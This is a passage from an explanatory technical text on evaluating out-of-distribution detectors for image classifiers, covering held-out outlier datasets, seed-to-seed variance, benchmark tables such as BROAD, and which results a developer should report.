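2. Choose its settings and threshold so that it separates the validation part of that dataset from a first outlier dataset.
3. Measure its accuracy on the test part of the in-distribution dataset and a second outlier dataset, giving both equal weight.
4. Repeat with other combinations of datasets and average the results.

They compared results on 308 such triplets with results from the usual procedure on 46 pairs of datasets. The most extreme result came from an ordinary classifier trained to tell the in-distribution dataset from the outliers. It was almost perfect when the test outliers came from the outlier dataset it had trained on. On a new outlier dataset, its average accuracy fell to 68%, where guessing gives 50%. When set to accept nearly all in-distribution images, it caught only about 36% of the new outliers.

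In general, the detectors with the most freedom to adapt to the first outlier dataset lost the most accuracy. ODIN, which has only a few settings, did best on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy stayed below 80%. These results are from 2019 and used older networks, so the percentages are weak evidence about current detectors. The design is still useful because it tests how a detector handles outliers it has not seen.

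*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, from October 2026, measured how misleading the weaker procedure can be. Lee and Kang split every outlier dataset into two halves. In one protocol, the detector was fitted on one half of a dataset and tested on the other. In the second, they fitted it on all the other outlier datasets and tested it on the same images as before. For a linear detector that used a classifier's features, the results on the two benchmarks were:

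| Benchmark | Measure | Other half of the same dataset | Dataset held out completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | AUROC | 0.989 | 0.917 |
| ImageNet | Outliers missed | 5% | 35% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 0.945 | 0.747 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outliers missed | 26% | 80% |

Holding out half the images keeps the detector from scoring well by memorising individual photographs, but both halves still share their dataset's peculiarities. A user who relied on the first protocol would expect the detector to miss one ImageNet outlier in twenty, but it would miss about one in three. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse on new datasets than a simple formula that was not fitted to outliers and had an AUROC of 0.808.

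Ordinary overfitting from too many parameters doesn't explain the drop. Lee and Kang trained detectors with 13 to 540,000 parameters on the same 13 measurements of each ImageNet image. As the number of parameters increased, the AUROC in the first protocol rose from 0.921 to 0.934, while the AUROC for held-out datasets fell from 0.902 to 0.898.

The gap between the two protocols depended more on whether the detector's input showed which known classes an image resembled. One detector received the distances from an image to every class average, in a fixed order. Another received the same distances sorted by size, which hides the class each distance belongs to. On ImageNet, the gap was 8.3 percentage points of AUROC with the unsorted list and 3.1 with the sorted one. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.8 and 6.8.

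A formula explains the gap for linear detectors. Draw an arrow from the average ordinary image to the average image of an outlier dataset, in the space of measurements that the detector uses. A detector fitted on that dataset measures how far an image lies along this arrow. A detector fitted on other datasets measures along their average arrow, which points at an angle θ to the first. If the arrow has length L in standard deviations, the separation between ordinary images and outliers falls from L to L cos θ, so the loss is

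L(1 − cos θ).

The average cosine was 0.91 for measurements that hide the classes and 0.42 for those that reveal them. If the arrow were three standard deviations long, the AUROC would fall from 0.98 to 0.97 with a cosine of 0.91, and to 0.81 with a cosine of 0.42. Across the ImageNet classifiers, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured losses.

This does not rule out all tuning on outliers. When Lee and Kang chose a single constant on the benchmark's designated validation dataset, the two protocols gave nearly the same AUROC. Fitting on more outlier datasets also reduced the gap between the protocols, but some gap remained even with their largest collections.

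### Retraining can change the answer

All these tests describe one trained model, and another training run can give very different results. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* (2023), trained the same network on CIFAR-10 ten times and changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the other chance elements of training. The classification accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. They then used seven detectors on each network to recognise house numbers:

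| Detector | Average AUROC | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.858 | 0.033 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.783 | 0.230 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.768 | 0.500 |

The nearest-neighbour detector could rank first or last among the seven depending on the seed. Even after ten runs, a 95% interval for its average is roughly 0.66 to 0.88. By comparison, the leading detector in a large benchmark the paper cites often beat the runner-up by less than 0.01.

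Szyc and colleagues also pooled CIFAR-10's training and test images and redrew the split ten times. Accuracy again hardly changed, but the nearest-neighbour AUROC for house numbers varied across a range of 0.117. Drawing a different sample of house numbers changed the results by only about 0.01, so a small standard error based on the number of test images can make a result look more precise than it is. They recommend training several times and reporting an interval.

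A detector's performance also depends on the classifier's training recipe. In Krumpl and colleagues' study of 56 ImageNet classifiers with the same architecture, the kind of outlier explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of classifier and detector explained another 21%, more than either did alone. Several detectors, including ReAct, did best or nearly best with the plain recipe that researchers usually test on, and worse with newer recipes.

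Higher classifier accuracy doesn't reliably mean better detection either. Average detection improved as accuracy rose to 76%, the level the plain recipe reached, then declined slightly. A published AUROC is therefore weak evidence of how the same detector will perform with a different classifier, and a developer needs to run the tests on the model that will be used.

Neither study reports how the train-test AUROC varies between runs. A detector's scores depend on the same features in both comparisons, so a pass in one training run may not hold in another.

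### Known classes under new conditions

A test for missed outliers also has to specify what counts as an outlier. Suppose the skin clinic buys a new camera. Its photographs show the same seven kinds of lesion but come from a different distribution, so they are out-of-distribution by the definition used here. Bitterwolf and colleagues would count them as in-distribution because they contain known classes. Shafaei and colleagues point out a similar ambiguity when a familiar object appears from an unseen angle, which changes the distribution without introducing a new object.

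Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, in *Expecting The Unexpected* (2024), built a benchmark called BROAD that includes such changes. It has twelve outlier sets for ImageNet, and four of them contain ordinary ImageNet photographs with strong blur, noise, snow or added brightness. Another contains photographs in which two known classes each take up a large area, such as a dog next to a cat, so that no single label is right. These are AUROCs for a vision transformer:

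| Detector | New classes | Blur, noise, snow, brightness | Two known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.906 | 0.786 | 0.719 |
| ViM | 0.958 | 0.798 | 0.685 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.974 | 0.833 | 0.634 |
| Mahalanobis, average of all layers | 0.892 | 0.956 | 0.261 |

The detector that was best at finding altered photographs scored images containing two classes as less out-of-distribution than in-distribution images. A good result on new classes therefore doesn't show that a detector will recognize other kinds of change.

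Whether a flag on an altered photograph is useful depends on what the user wants it for. Guille-Escuret and colleagues score detectors on altered photographs in two ways. In the first, the detector should flag every altered photograph. In the second, it only has to separate the altered photographs that the classifier gets wrong from the unaltered ones that it gets right. Detectors that did well on one measure generally did well on the other, but the number of useful flags can still differ greatly between the two measures.

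Suppose the clinic takes 1,000 photographs with the new camera. The classifier gets 900 right, and the detector flags 300, including 80 of the 100 errors. If the goal is to detect the change of camera, the detector should have flagged every photograph and flagged only 30%. If the goal is to catch wrong diagnoses, it caught 80% of them and raised 220 unnecessary flags. A developer should decide which result counts before running the test.

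### What to report

A useful description of a detector needs at least three results for the same trained model:

1. The train-test AUROC, its standard error and the number of samples in each set. With 45,000 training images and 10,000 test images, this might be 0.514 with a standard error of 0.003. The histograms belong next to it. If the developer trained the model several times, the range across runs should be there too.
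2. The false alarm rate on ordinary samples that played no part in training, tuning or setting the threshold, along with the target rate. If 5,000 samples set a threshold for a 5% target and another 5,000 test it, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points. A rate of 5.3% is then consistent with the target, and a rate of 8% isn't.
3. The share of outliers missed at that same threshold, on at least one dataset that nobody used to fit or tune the detector. The developer should say what kind of outliers they are and how someone checked that the set contains no familiar objects. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the random detector would miss about 95% of them, and the detector that never flags anything would miss them all.
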